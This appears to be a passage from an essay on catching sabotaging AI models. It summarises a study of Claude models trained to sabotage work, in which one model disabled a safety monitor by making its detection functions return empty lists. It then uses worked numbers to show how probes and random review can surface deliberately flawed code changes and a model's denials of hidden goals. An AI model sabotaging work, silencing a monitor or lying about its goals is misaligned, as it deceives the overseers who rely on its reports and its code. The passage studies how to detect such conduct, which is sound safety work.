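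Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three Claude models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without teaching them to hide it. They added two harmless models and ran an automated auditor that produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours, or less than four seconds per transcript, to identify the saboteurs.

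The researcher classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's report identified only one of the three saboteurs because its averages and summaries obscured the evidence from the other two, although the auditor had scored nearly all the incriminating transcripts correctly when it judged them individually. Those scores were too crude to classify the models, but the researcher could do so by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a model had "repaired" a crashing safety monitor by making its detection functions return empty lists.

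Those scores came from the models' behaviour, but evidence from the inside of a model could serve the same purpose. Suppose a model makes 10,000 changes to a company's code, 100 of them contain a deliberate flaw, and reviewers have time to read 400. If they choose at random, they will read about four of the flawed ones. Now suppose a probe flags 94% of the flawed changes and 3% of the others, as in the experiment with the two denials. It flags

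$$0.94\times100+0.03\times9{,}900=94+297=391$$

changes. The reviewers can read all of them, including 94 of the 100 flawed ones. Real code would probably be harder for the probe, but a much worse one would still help. If it flagged half of the flawed changes and 5% of the rest, reviewers who read 400 of the 545 flagged changes would reach about 37 flaws.

This use avoids much of the objection because the probe only flags changes for reviewers, who still judge each one on its merits. A false alarm wastes some of their reading time, but it can't get a bad change accepted.

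Missed flaws are more dangerous, because people may be less careful with changes that the probe didn't flag, and a hostile generator may have learned to avoid detection. Spending some of the review time on randomly chosen changes therefore makes sense. If the probe were missing all 100 flaws, 100 random reviews would have about a 63% chance of including at least one, and finding one would give the team reason not to rely on the probe.

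Explanations can also help a team direct its effort. A team that knows about Gemma's trouble with parameter names can look first at functions whose names suggest a range, or rename the parameters before asking the model. If the explanation is wrong, the team loses a little time.

All of this assumes that a reviewer can recognise a flaw after being pointed to the right place. When a model recommends a chess move that nobody can evaluate, or denies having a hidden goal, the reviewer can't check the answer and has to rely entirely on the evidence about the model, which may be wrong. A probe that catches 94% of lies in a laboratory is much better than taking the model's word for it, but it would be a weak basis for an irreversible decision.
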